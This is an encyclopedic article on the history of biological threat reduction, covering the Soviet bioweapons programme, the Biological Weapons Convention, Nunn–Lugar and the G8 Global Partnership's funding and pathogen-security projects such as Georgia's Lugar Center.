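# Biological threat reduction and the G8 Global Partnership: nonproliferation aimed at pathogens, laboratories and know-how

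## The Soviet legacy and the first decade of threat reduction (1991–2001)

Biological threat reduction is security assistance in which one government funds and helps carry out work in another country to keep dangerous pathogens, laboratories and weapons skills away from people who would spread disease on purpose. The main effort of this kind is the US Biological Threat Reduction Program (BTRP), which the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency runs. For some years it was called the Cooperative Biological Engagement Program. It concentrates on "especially dangerous pathogens", a short list based on the US government's register of Select Agents.

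The Biological Threat Reduction Program (BTRP) is the biological part of Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), which Congress began in 1991 to help secure and destroy the weapons of mass destruction of a collapsing Soviet Union. In 2002 the G8 countries founded a multinational counterpart, the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, which the G7 now leads and which has 31 members. Both efforts grew out of the Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest any state had built, and the lack of any means to inspect it under the Biological Weapons Convention.

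### The Biological Weapons Convention

The US National Academies trace the international ban on biological weapons to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned their use in war but not their development. The United States and the Soviet Union both developed them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, banned development, production and stockpiling.

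The BWC has no inspection system. According to CISSM (2019), a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, the Soviet Union would not consider on-site verification before 1986. Verification is also difficult because biology is dual-use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon. Because the BWC permits research for peaceful purposes, finding such equipment does not in itself establish a violation, and much depends on what the owners intend.

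At a review conference in 1991, the United States blocked proposals to open negotiations on a verification system, arguing, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reports it, that no international body could verify compliance. Formal talks on a protocol began in 1995 but ended in 2001 without agreement on a regime that could give confidence in compliance, according to *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (2022), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

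### The Soviet programme and its collapse

Soviet work on biological weapons began in 1928 in Red Army laboratories. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) describes two systems that later ran side by side, the older of which belonged to the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's 15th Directorate ran institutes in Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk and a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. According to CISSM (2013), the Military Industrial Commission oversaw every Soviet weapon, from the building of the factory to the finished product.

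The newer system, Biopreparat, was a civilian front. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers founded it in 1973, a year after the Soviet Union signed the BWC. It was an association of some 40 research and production sites. It officially answered to the civilian administration for the microbiological industry and did manage real civilian biotechnology, but the Ministry of Defence funded it and its head was a lieutenant general. Two other networks had peripheral roles in the programme. Institutes under the Ministry of Agriculture studied diseases of crops and livestock, and the Ministry of Health's anti-plague institutes did mainly civilian epidemiology, with some defensive research for the military.

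Outside estimates of the programme's size vary considerably. The most widely cited figure, 60,000 staff at about 50 institutes, comes from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, who defected to the United States in 1992. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* notes that some American experts have challenged his assertions. The National Research Council's *The Biological Threat Reduction Program of the Department of Defense* (2007) gives 30,000 to 40,000 specialists in up to 40 facilities. For nonproliferation, the number of people with usable weapons skills matters more than either total. A senior official of the International Science and Technology Center, a Moscow body that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, told GAO that perhaps 5,000 senior scientists posed a significant risk and another 10,000 staff had relevant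 skills.

Moscow stopped paying for the sites in Kazakhstan in 1991 and 1992. Many specialists left the Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk, some for commercial firms and some for other countries. The director and part of the staff of an agricultural weapons institute outside Almaty went to work in Russia. After the Russian garrison abandoned Vozrozhdeniye Island in 1992, people from the surrounding region carried off what equipment they could. Kazakhstan's new government knew little about any of these places, since all of them had reported to Moscow. The institutes in Russia survived but shrank. Managers at six of them that GAO auditors visited in December 1999 said they had lost as much as half their workforce and had let administrative and support staff go to keep their senior scientists.

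The managers' choice makes sense given how weapons knowledge is passed on. Explicit knowledge can be written down, as in the technical documentation on production methods that Stepnogorsk issued. Tacit knowledge is skill learned through practice and from other people, which written instructions do not fully convey. When the Soviet authorities transferred work from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk between 1984 and 1987, they sent core specialists along with the equipment, which suggests that they did not expect documents alone to be enough.

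Western officials feared a "brain drain" of such people to hostile states or terrorist groups. State and Defense Department officials told GAO that Iran and other countries had intensified their efforts to acquire expertise and materials from the institutes since 1997, but the public record offers little evidence to test this official assessment. Kathleen Vogel, in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, argued that how such knowledge and skills would spread remained poorly understood.

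### The Nunn–Lugar Act

The American response began as a nuclear measure. A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 raised the prospect that nobody would be in firm control of the Soviet arsenal. That November Congress passed the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, which Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had proposed as an amendment to a bill on conventional forces in Europe. It allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million of its own budget on the problem. Nikitin and Woolf (2014), in *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, quote the three aims in the statute:

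- to destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons;
- to transport, store, disable and safeguard weapons in connection with their destruction;
- to establish verifiable safeguards against their proliferation.

Biological weapons were covered only under "other weapons", but Nunn had both them and the people who made them in mind. He warned that the alternative to disarmament was "the greatest proliferation of nuclear weapons, nuclear materials, and scientific know-how" in history, and he ended his list of what might spread with "even biological weapons".

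In 1992 Congress widened the threat reduction mission to include, among other things, preventing the diversion of weapons-related scientific expertise. "Knowledge-focused nonproliferation" is an analyst's label, not an official programme name, for efforts aimed at what people know and can do rather than at guarding materials.

### Why the Trilateral Agreement failed

Three governments tried inspections before much American money reached the biological institutes. Late in 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and revealed a programme far larger than Western intelligence had assumed. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited American and British experts to visit. They toured four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, after long negotiations over terms that gave the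 hosts time to clean up. Officials kept them out of some laboratories by claiming a quarantine and, at one site, contradicted their own technical staff about the research there. Early in 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. CISSM calls this the only case of a superpower confessing that it had totally violated a post-war arms control treaty.

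In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement that became known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia declared that it had ended offensive research and agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. The statement also provided for working groups on topics including the conversion of weapons sites to civilian use and long-term exchanges of scientists. Only the visits took place. American and British teams went to four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, and at three of them saw evidence of biological activity after 1975 that did not fit a civilian purpose.

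The process then stalled over reciprocity, access and candour. Russia insisted on visits in return, which is ordinary practice in arms control but drew attention away from the one party that had admitted a violation. When Russian inspectors asked to see two Pfizer sites in the United States in February 1994, the company feared for its trade secrets and agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The rules allowed two days for each visit and defined a "site" in legal terms, so a team could not enter another organisation's neighbouring premises. Washington and London gave Moscow confidential accounts of their own past programmes, but the account Russia provided in October 1994 fell well short of what they had expected.

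Russia also never opened its military laboratories, so visitors could see only the outer part of the programme. Political interest faded as other business with Moscow looked more likely to succeed. The last step was an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to the US secretary of state, which went unanswered.

The visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites the teams saw, but they could not settle whether Russia was complying at the time, and better rules would probably not have been enough. The National Research Council concluded that even intrusive inspections, with outside observers working in selected laboratories, cannot give complete assurance, because too many facilities, machines and specialists have dual-use capabilities. The American drug industry's hostility to the Russian visits contributed to Washington's rejection of the draft BWC protocol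 in July 2001.

### Why paid cooperation went ahead

By 1994 the Biopreparat institutes were no longer paying salaries and their staff were increasingly desperate, according to the National Academies' *A Strategic Vision for Biological Threat Reduction* (2020). This largely explains why the directors admitted foreign collaborators after the government had obstructed foreign inspectors. Collaborators brought grants and needed regular access to the laboratories to do the work. Unlike inspectors, who came to establish whether an institute had broken a treaty, they did not require a confession or any agreement about the past.

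Cooperation started more slowly in biology than in the nuclear and chemical fields. The National Research Council gives three reasons: the work was dual-use, which made former adversaries wary of each other; the United States had run no offensive programme for more than 20 years; and Russia's weak pharmaceutical sector offered few civilian jobs. BTRP grew out of eight pilot projects in Russia that the council had proposed in 1997.

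The Congressional Research Service divides American projects at the institutes into four kinds: joint research, dismantlement, biosafety and biosecurity. Joint research gave former weapons scientists work, and dismantlement removed surplus buildings and equipment. English speakers often confuse the other two. Biosafety measures, such as ventilation that keeps contaminated air inside a laboratory, prevent accidental exposure or release. Biosecurity measures, such as moving scattered pathogen collections into one locked store that only named staff may enter, prevent theft and deliberate misuse.

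From fiscal year 1994 to 1999, the United States allocated about $20 million to joint research. The grants reached more than 2,200 people, including at least 745 senior weapons scientists. By the Moscow official's estimates, this was about 15 per cent of the people at risk. American officials also gained at least some access to more than 30 of about 50 non-military institutes. Officials told GAO that the programmes had denied Iran and others access to expertise at more than 15 institutes, but this claim is much harder to check than the grant figures because it concerns offers that nobody took up.

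GAO's auditors worried that the plan to spend about $220 million over the next five years might sustain Russia's weapons infrastructure, keep offensive skills in practice, or pay for offensive research. The Pentagon and its partners relied on written assurances from the institutes, reviews of each project and financial audits. GAO pointed out that none of these would stop a scientist from later using the same skills in one of the military institutes that remained closed to the United States. The National Academies' committee took a more favourable view in 2020, judging that contact between scientists had reduced the risk of proliferation when negotiation and inspection failed. BTRP alone sponsored that study, and the committee's case for the 1990s rests mainly on how many people and institutes took part.

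### Stepnogorsk: a result that could be counted

The decade's clearest biological result came at the Stepnogorsk plant on the Kazakh steppe. Soviet planners had built the plant to produce anthrax weapons if the country mobilised for total war. It employed about 800 people in 1991 and never ran at full capacity.

The first American project there tried to convert the plant and failed. A joint venture between the plant's successor company, Biomedpreparat, and an American firm was to make vitamins and antibiotics, with $2.8 million of its $5.8 million in funding coming from the US government. Bozheyeva and colleagues attribute the collapse mostly to ordinary business troubles. The utility supplier cut off service over unpaid bills, and the partners had signed contracts before evaluating each other properly and worked together badly. Kazakhstan's government stopped its own conversion funding in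 1995.

The two governments then turned to demolition and signed a contract in December 1996. According to *Joint Stock Company “Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center”*, a site profile from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that Nunn has co-chaired, contractors first took samples, drew up an inventory and set up a safety laboratory, finishing in May 1998. They had dismantled three buildings by September 2000, and dismantled two former production buildings in 2006. Kazakhstan had inherited the plant from Moscow and had no weapons programme of its own to protect. The Pentagon also hoped to spend $39 million on consolidating and dismantling facilities in Russia, but needed Russian consent.

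Evaluators of threat reduction programmes distinguish output, outcome and impact. Output is what a programme delivers, such as the dismantled buildings at Stepnogorsk. Outcome is what its partners can then do. For example, the United States equipped an environmental laboratory at Stepnogorsk in 1998 for $750,000, and the outcome would be Kazakhstani staff testing for contamination without American help. Impact is how much the threat falls as a result.

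The impact of threat reduction at Stepnogorsk depended partly on the buildings, which could no longer be used to make weapons, and partly on what happened to the people who had worked in them. In 1998 the seven small businesses under Biomedpreparat, which made syringes, tablets and other civilian goods, employed 113 people, equal to about one-seventh of the plant's 1991 staff. An inventory of demolished buildings could not show where the other workers had gone or who was paying them.

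## The G8 pledge of 2002 and where the money went (2002–2010)

Through the 1990s American officials worried mainly that hostile states would acquire Soviet weapons, materials or experts, though some already worried about terrorists. Nikitin and Woolf report that experts warned Congress in 1996 that Russian nuclear and chemical sites, with crumbling security and poor accounting, could become a source for terrorists. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made terrorist acquisition the main concern. Al-Qaeda had shown that it would kill thousands of people, and it had been open about wanting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That autumn, letters carrying anthrax spores killed five people in the United States.

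When concern shifted from states to terrorists, securing badly guarded stocks became the priority. A terrorist group has fewer resources than a state and would probably find it easier to steal a finished weapon, or material close to being one, than to spend years recruiting experts and building plants, as a state can.

### What the G8 agreed at Kananaskis

The leaders of the G8 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain, the United States and Russia) met at Kananaskis in Alberta, Canada, in June 2002. Canada held the chair and had been negotiating since late 2001. According to The Trench's *Response is failure in the primary mission of preventing CBW*, both the money and foreign access to Russia's most secure sites were hard to agree on, and the deal closed only at the summit.

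In its statement of 27 June, the G8 (2002) committed its members to preventing "terrorists, or those that harbour them" from acquiring nuclear, chemical, radiological and biological weapons. It called on all countries to adopt six principles:

- strengthen the treaties against proliferation and the institutions that carry them out;
- account for dangerous items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport;
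- protect the facilities that hold them;
- improve border controls and policing against smuggling;
- control exports, including goods that appear on no control list but could help a weapons programme;
- reduce stocks, by disposing of surplus fissile material, eliminating all chemical weapons and minimising holdings of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

The G8 justified its call to reduce stocks by arguing that this would make terrorists less likely to acquire them. This reasoning applies better to plutonium and nerve agents, which are hard to make, than to pathogens. Someone with a live sample and the right skills can grow more, so a country that destroys most of its collections must still guard the rest.

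The G8 also adopted nine guidelines for new projects, several of which dealt with problems that had troubled earlier work in Russia. Donors could monitor and audit the work, and their representatives were to have adequate access to the sites. Each project needed clear milestones, and a donor could suspend or end it if the recipient missed them. Recipient governments would exempt the assistance from taxes and duties and protect donor governments, their staff and their contractors against legal claims. This protection was important for firms handling plutonium or nerve agents, because one accident could cost far more than the contract was worth. The remaining guidelines covered environmental safety, peaceful use, open procurement, diplomatic privileges and the protection of sensitive information. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *10 Plus 10 Over 10 Program*, President Vladimir Putin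 agreed to give other donors the access, tax exemptions and liability protection that Russia already gave the United States.

G8 members pledged to raise "up to $20 billion" over ten years. The United States promised half and the other seven members, including Russia, the rest, a formula that became known as "10 plus 10 over 10". The Arms Control Association's 2007 assessment, *Kananaskis at Five*, points out that the American half continued the annual budgets of existing programmes. The new money therefore had to come mostly from the other members. There was no common fund. Each government chose its own projects, negotiated its own agreements with the recipient and could count any money it released after the summit. Countries to which Russia owed money could also offer to exchange debt for project spending.

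### The four priorities

The G8 named four priority concerns, initially in Russia. Pathogens and biological laboratories were not among them.

Russia had declared 40,000 tons of chemical agents at seven sites. The stockpile included more than four million artillery shells filled with nerve agent, which thieves could have carried away. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, gave Russia until April 2007 to destroy them all, a deadline later extended to April 2012. When Russia ratified the treaty in 1997, its officials made clear that they would need foreign help.

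**Dismantling nuclear submarines.** The Russian navy had retired 198 nuclear-powered submarines. Many sat leaking at their moorings for years, some with spent reactor fuel still aboard.

**Disposing of fissile material.** Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. The Arms Control Association cited an estimate of 1,250 tons of weapons-usable material in Russia, with more than 600 tons outside warheads.

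Donors funded work for former weapons scientists mainly through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow and a sister centre in Kyiv. Biological specialists were eligible alongside nuclear, chemical and missile specialists.

### Pledges and spending

The fullest public accounting dates from 2007, halfway through the ten-year pledge. The Arms Control Association estimated that members had spent about $7.9 billion, or 41 per cent of what they had pledged. All its figures are estimates that vary with exchange rates. The figure for Canada's pledge comes from the Government of Canada's *Summative Evaluation of the Global Partnership Program* (2013).

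| Donor | Pledge (year of figure) | Spent by 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $10 billion (2002) | less than half |
| Russia | $2 billion (2007) | slightly more than the pledge |
| European Union | $1.4 billion (2007) | more than half |
| Italy | $1.4 billion (2002) | about 3 per cent, or $42 million |
| France | $1 billion (2002) | about 14 per cent, or $140 million |
| Canada | C$1 billion (2002) | less than half |
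| Denmark | $24 million (2007) | slightly more than the pledge |
| All members | about $19 billion (2007) | about $7.9 billion |

Figures by purpose are less complete, and few cover all donors. The biological figures in the next table come from Spector's 2005 testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, *The G-8 Global Partnership and the Gleneagles Summit*.

| Purpose | Pledged or committed | Spent or received |
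|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and fissile material | about $4.3 billion, all members (2007) | – |
| Chemical weapons destruction | $1.65 billion, foreign donors, Russian count (2006) | about $2.1 billion, Arms Control Association count (2007); $300–400 million, Russian counts (2006–07) |
| Submarine dismantlement | $1.4 billion, foreign donors, Russian count (2006) | $313 million, Russian count (mid-2006) |
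| Former weapons scientists | C$180 million, Canada only (initial plan) | nearly C$100 million, Canada only (2003–2012) |
| Biological security and scientists | about $65 million, United States; €5 million, France (April 2004) | £20,000, Britain (2002–03) |

The two counts for chemical weapons differ so much because Russian officials counted mainly the money that passed through Russian ministries. Donors usually paid contractors from their own countries, who could oversee the work and account for the spending. Some shortfalls were real by either count. Italy had promised about $400 million for a chemical weapons destruction plant and $430 million for submarines, but a budget deficit and a dispute over liability held up both. Russian officials complained that such delays made projects difficult, and sometimes impossible, to plan.

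The work Russia most wanted eventually got done. By 2011, according to the G8 (2011), 190 of the 198 submarines had been defuelled and dismantled, and Russia had destroyed nearly half of its chemical stockpile. The main result on plutonium was still a promise, a protocol signed in April 2010 under which the United States and Russia would each dispose of at least 34 tonnes. The G8's own account of the partnership's first nine years reports only "some preliminary work on biological security".

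### How small the biological share was

In April 2004 William Potter, the director of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, told a conference in Moscow that "practically nothing is being done on biological security issues except by the United States". The United States had committed about $55 million to protecting biological facilities in the former Soviet Union and $10 million to redirecting biological weapons scientists, together less than 1 per cent of its ten-year pledge. France had committed €5 million, also less than 1 per cent of its total, though Potter had to infer this from a vague budget line about security at "highly sensitive Russian laboratories". Sweden had set aside about $130,000, roughly 1 per cent of its pledge. Potter's deputy, Leonard Spector, repeated the figures to Congress a year later.

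These figures leave out some biological work. Canada had promised the ISTC C$18 million a year for five years, and part of that went to biologists. Even if all C$90 million had gone to them, it would have been 9 per cent of the Canadian pledge. The American figure covers only what Washington had committed by 2004, with eight years of the pledge still to run. Biology's shares might therefore have been somewhat larger than Potter's figures, but it was clearly a minor part of the Partnership in its early years.

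### Why donors spent so little on biology

One explanation is that Russia's military biological laboratories, closed to inspectors in the 1990s, were still closed to foreigners in 2007, according to the Arms Control Association. Donors could not fund work there without Russia's consent. But they could have spent the money elsewhere, including at Russian civilian institutes that already worked with Americans. Outside Russia, Spector's colleagues had studied the old Soviet anti-plague institutes in Central Asia, the Caucasus and other regions, and reported that nearly all of them kept collections of dangerous pathogens under highly insecure conditions. The G8 had offered from the start to negotiate with other former Soviet states.

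Restricted access did not stop spending in the nuclear field either. The Arms Control Association's *The Global Partnership* reports that Russia refused access to warhead storage sites where foreign equipment had already been installed. Donors had reason to be more cautious with biology because, as GAO had warned, aid might end up supporting offensive research, a risk that guarding warheads did not carry. Secrecy therefore probably explains why there were no projects at the military biological sites, but it cannot explain the neglect of pathogen collections elsewhere.

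Disputes over liability and access did a great deal of damage, mostly to programmes outside biology. By mid-2005 an argument over who would pay for an accident had stalled the plutonium disposition programme for at least two years, leaving hundreds of millions of dollars unspent. Visa problems, customs delays and taxation slowed projects in every field. These obstacles explain why donors were slow to spend money they had already assigned, but biology's difficulty was that donors had assigned it very little. Some donors found ways around the obstacles, as Canada did by working under Britain's existing agreement with Russia.

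Donors may also have preferred results they could count. The Kananaskis guidelines called for milestones, and these were easy to define for submarines, which cost about $7 million each to dismantle and could be counted as they were removed. Canada's evaluators reported that its programme had dismantled 16 retired submarines and recovered more than 8,000 spent fuel assemblies. They found some progress in securing biological materials and facilities, but had more difficulty determining whether the biological projects had reduced health risks or strengthened nonproliferation. This is good evidence that biological work was harder to report on. It is plausible that donors avoided it for this reason, but the evaluation does not show that they did.

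The evidence that Russia's preferences influenced spending is more direct. In a 2009 report, the G8 described chemical weapons and submarines as "the two programmes which Russia considers to be of primary importance". Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, testified to Congress in June 2005 and credited allies with real progress in these "areas of high priority for Russia", but complained that too few projects dealt with the core danger of the most dangerous materials reaching the most dangerous people (Flournoy, 2005). Russia was a G8 member as well as the main recipient, and it was spending its own money on both programmes. It also had a treaty deadline for destroying its chemical weapons, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to report how much work remained.

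Donors had their own reasons to agree. Submarines were leaking into the Barents Sea and the Sea of Japan, close to Norway and Japan, and Canada's evaluators listed a reduced environmental threat to Arctic shores among the Canadian programme's achievements. Spector thought dismantling submarines without strategic missiles did little to keep weapons from terrorists, although he saw value in securing their fuel.

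Canada's later budgets offer a rough test of these explanations. Its original plan gave C$300 million each to submarines and chemical weapons and had no separate line for biology. In 2007, with the submarine and chemical work well advanced, Ottawa made biology a separate part of the programme and allotted it about C$101 million of the C$387 million it planned to transfer to projects between 2008 and 2013, or roughly a quarter. Since Russia's military laboratories were no more open than before, the change suggests that biology had been delayed mainly by Russia's preference for other work, and that closed laboratories were a secondary obstacle. American budgets also shifted toward biology, which by fiscal year 2014 made up nearly 60 per cent of the Pentagon's request for threat reduction.

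### Biological projects by other donors

Among biological programmes with public budgets, Canada's was the largest after the American one. It began with small grants through the Moscow and Kyiv centres, then concentrated on Kyrgyzstan, a poor Central Asian state with several collections of dangerous pathogens. According to *Canada-Kyrgyz Cooperation to Combat BW Proliferation and the Spread*, a set of slides from Canada's Global Partnership Program, Canada was renovating three Ministry of Health facilities, in Bishkek, Osh and Karakol, for $1.3 million. It also provided three vehicles for carrying dangerous goods, arranged staff training and helped modernise the country's biosafety and biosecurity rules.

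After 2008, Canada's work on physical security for pathogens focused mainly on a planned laboratory in Bishkek. It was to be built to containment level 3, the standard for work with microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled. In 2009 Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that approves spending, authorised C$39 million for the laboratory, and later raised the figure to C$57 million. Britain agreed in 2010 to pay for key equipment. The project collapsed just before construction was due to start, so Canada delivered less than its larger biological budget suggests.

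Britain spent £20,000 in 2002–03 preparing its first biological project, at a plant health institute in Georgia, and expected to spend another £200,000 the following year, but Potter heard from a colleague that the money had gone to the ISTC instead. The UK government's *Global Threat Reduction Programme* describes a significant expansion of Britain's biological work in 2009 and 2010. The Ministry of Defence ran the programme with help from British public health and veterinary agencies. Its projects included training in biosafety and diagnosis, surveillance of crop diseases and joint research on how the immune system responds to anthrax vaccines. Most of the work in the former Soviet Union went through the ISTC.

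The European Union instead funded the World Health Organization, supporting activities worth €2.1 million between April 2008 and December 2011, according to the United Nations (2013). These activities covered biosafety and biosecurity in laboratories and during transport.

### Beyond the former Soviet Union

The Partnership added donors faster than recipient countries. Thirteen more countries and the European Union joined as donors in the first two years, with contributions ranging from $75,000 to several hundred million dollars a year. Ukraine had adopted the Kananaskis documents by June 2003, when the G8 told its chair to begin talks with other possible recipients. Work in Ukraine began in 2004 and included some biosecurity by 2009.

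The United States reportedly sought a second "10 plus 10 over 10" pledge at the 2007 summit, but Germany, the host, wanted to concentrate on economic growth and the developing world. The leaders agreed only to discuss the Partnership's geographical scope and whether it should continue after 2012. At the 2008 summit in Toyako, Japan, they decided that the Partnership would address proliferation risks worldwide and admit new participants case by case.

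Some governments moved quickly after that. In June 2009 Canada's programme gained authority to spend up to C$50 million outside the former Soviet Union. Britain signed agreements with the US State Department, the World Health Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health to help fund laboratory safety and security in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere. When the G8 met at Muskoka, Canada, in June 2010, it noted that several partners were already running biological security projects in various regions. The leaders promised to continue the expansion and to finish the chemical weapons and submarine work in Russia before the mandate ended in 2012.

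## Securing pathogen collections and laboratories (2002–2013)

While most G8 donors were paying to scrap submarines and destroy nerve agent, the Pentagon's Biological Threat Reduction Program (BTRP) was putting its money into laboratories. It spent more than $430 million between fiscal years 1998 and 2007. According to the National Research Council, 63 per cent went to laboratory safety and security and a new disease-reporting network, 14.5 per cent to joint research, 3.5 per cent to demolishing weapons plants, and 19 per cent to administration.

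Pentagon officials reasoned that terrorists who wanted a biological weapon would first need a live culture, and that old Soviet collections were a likely place to look for one. They planned to gather each country's especially dangerous pathogens into one secure building, enter them in a database, and link the building to clinics and veterinary stations that could report unusual outbreaks.

### From agreement to central store

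Each project depended on an agreement between Washington and the partner government. The Pentagon used these agreements to require partners to send it strains from their collections, but sent none in return. Disagreements over terms delayed work, and in April 2007 a tax dispute was still holding up Kazakhstan's central laboratory. Russia had no agreement covering BTRP, so its former weapons institutes received safety and security upgrades but no central laboratory or reporting network.

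American staff then had to find out which laboratories held dangerous strains. The partner country's ministries had this information, and the National Research Council warned that some might not share it. Their reluctance limited the later work, because a project could move only the strains it knew about. It could finish on schedule and miss an undeclared freezer without anyone noticing. Most partner governments worried less than Washington did about terrorists stealing plague. The council's committee thought ministries would share more if they saw the programme helping with everyday diseases such as tuberculosis and influenza.

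The next step was to move strains from regional stations into the central store. BTRP assumed that every strain of certain species had to be moved, whether or not it was virulent. Fewer sites are easier to guard, but the National Research Council pointed out that local laboratories need live cultures of local diseases for diagnosis and research. However, each small laboratory that keeps strains needs its own equipment, reliable supplies and trained staff. The council's committee wanted experienced researchers, as well as biosafety experts, to help plan where strains should be kept.

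Committee members who visited the upgraded buildings judged the new physical security necessary and impressive. They were more critical of the American contractors, who worked to tight schedules, sometimes taught courses that were too simple and did not always appreciate the long Soviet tradition of guarding virulent strains. A Kazakhstani project manager complained of freezers whose plugs did not fit local sockets and a centrifuge rotor that did not match the tubes. A Georgian scientist said contractors bought growth media and enzymes so early that they expired before anyone needed them.

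In at least one reported case, American security equipment stopped a theft, though outside the former Soviet Union. According to the National Research Council, systems that the US government had installed stopped an attempt to rob the pathogen collection at Indonesia's central laboratory for animal health in May 2007. The information came from the State Department, which was running its own biosecurity programme in Indonesia. The case suggests that thieves do target such collections, but it is little evidence of how often.

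### The central laboratory in Georgia

Georgia was the first country to get the full system. Its national repository of bacteria and viruses dates from 1971 and grew out of a Soviet anti-plague station, according to *NCDC / Lugar Center Capacities and Current Activities* (Imnadze, 2018), a presentation from Georgia's National Center for Disease Control and Public Health. The new building was to hold two repositories, one for human and one for animal pathogens, and a small suite of containment level 3 laboratories.

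The Defense Threat Reduction Agency broke ground on the laboratory outside Tbilisi in August 2004 and opened it in March 2011, but the building was not yet fully working. *The Birth of a Laboratory* (Soares, 2012), an article for the US Army, reported that the agency was still adjusting the building's systems in June 2012 and expected them to work fully by early 2013. The Georgian news site Agenda.ge reports that the laboratory passed to the Georgian government in 2013 and reached full capacity that year, about nine years after construction began.

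Estimates of the cost vary widely:

- In 2007 the National Research Council expected a central laboratory to cost $60 million to build and equip.
- When the laboratory opened, Civil Georgia's *U.S.-Funded 100 mln Bio Lab Opens in Tbilisi* (2011) gave the cost as $100 million.
- The U.S. Army Medical Research Directorate-Georgia's *Lugar Center supports Georgian NCDC on COVID-19 response* (2020) put American funding for construction at $150 million.
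- Agenda.ge gives an American contribution of $350 million, which probably includes the wider network of Georgian laboratories.

The laboratory, now called the Richard G. Lugar Center for Public Health Research, belongs to Georgia. A government decree of 7 May, reported by the news site DFWatch, dissolved the separate body that had held it and gave its property to the disease-control centre. BTRP had planned to pay for the upkeep of each laboratory it built during a five-year "warranty" period. Consistent with this plan, Georgia has paid for maintenance since 2018, according to JAMnews' *Talk of stopping projects*.

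Foreign donors still pay for much of the science. In 2017 the centre received 9.5 million lari (about $3.8 million), roughly 60 per cent of it through grants and projects, most of them from abroad. The other 3.8 million lari (about $1.5 million) covered salaries, operations, supplies and guards. The National Research Council had expected running costs of at least $5 million a year, although the 2017 budget may leave out maintenance that the United States was still covering. Guards cost only $168,000, so losing foreign grants would damage the centre's research much more than its ability to guard its freezers. In August 2022 the centre had grants and major projects worth about 10 million lari from the United States, the European Union and the United Nations, according to JAMnews, which later reported talk of the laboratory losing American support.

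The committee had doubted that each country would use a containment level 3 laboratory often enough to justify its cost, and suggested regional laboratories instead. Imnadze reports that staff in Georgia use the containment rooms to diagnose dangerous pathogens 550 to 750 times a year, or two or three times each working day. But a second set of rooms, meant for work with infected animals, failed certification because of faults in the floor joints, wall coverings and seals. The centre uses those rooms for less dangerous work and does not expect to need more high-containment space soon.

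### Kazakhstan and the other planned laboratories

The order was different in Kazakhstan, where BTRP built and renovated regional monitoring stations and trained staff to diagnose outbreaks while the tax dispute delayed the central laboratory. The stations could start collecting disease reports at once, but Kazakhstan had to wait for the single secure store meant to protect its strains. By June 2007 BTRP officials said they were making progress on the tax question, and the United States and Kazakhstan eventually built a laboratory in Almaty.

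The National Research Council estimated the same costs for Kazakhstan's laboratory as for Georgia's. The council's committee was worried because the Pentagon had earmarked about $250 million for such laboratories across the region but had not worked out who would pay to run them after their five-year warranties ended. The Pentagon intended to build others in Uzbekistan and Ukraine. Azerbaijan was to finance its own with American technical help, and the Pentagon expected Canada and the European Union to pay for one in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, a project that later collapsed.

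### The inventory, the reporting network and the sharing of strains

Once strains reached a central store, staff entered them in the Pathogen Asset Control System, a database that BTRP supplied. It records what a collection holds and tracks the movement of samples. Georgian staff also keep written logs. They audit the especially dangerous strains once a year and the less dangerous ones twice. The audit of February 2018, as Imnadze reports it, included these holdings:

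| Pathogen | Disease | Strains | Vials |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bacillus anthracis* | anthrax | 580 | 1,461 |
| *Brucella* | brucellosis | 119 | 419 |
| *Francisella tularensis* | tularaemia | 104 | 351 |
| *Clostridium botulinum* | botulism | 96 | 192 |
| *Yersinia pestis* | plague | 46 | 250 |

The second electronic system handles disease reports. BTRP called the whole arrangement the Threat Agent Detection and Response network. Doctors and vets report suspicious cases to regional monitoring stations, which investigate and analyse them. The central laboratory confirms the diagnosis and supports mobile teams sent to outbreaks. The software quickly passes the data to national authorities and American counterparts, because an unusual outbreak might be the first sign of an attack. By 2018 Georgia's system had 200 data entry points.

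In 2006 the National Research Council judged the network well designed for American security aims, but said it had to outlast American funding and cover more than the 16 agents and diseases that interested the Pentagon. In 2007 the council's committee added that BTRP had designed the network with little consultation in the region and was neglecting the people who investigate outbreaks in the field. The committee also expected many false alarms if the software forwarded every entry automatically. The Pentagon accepted this risk, apparently because specialists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could pick out the false alarms. The committee replied that local institutions would eventually have to do this themselves and should start from the outset.

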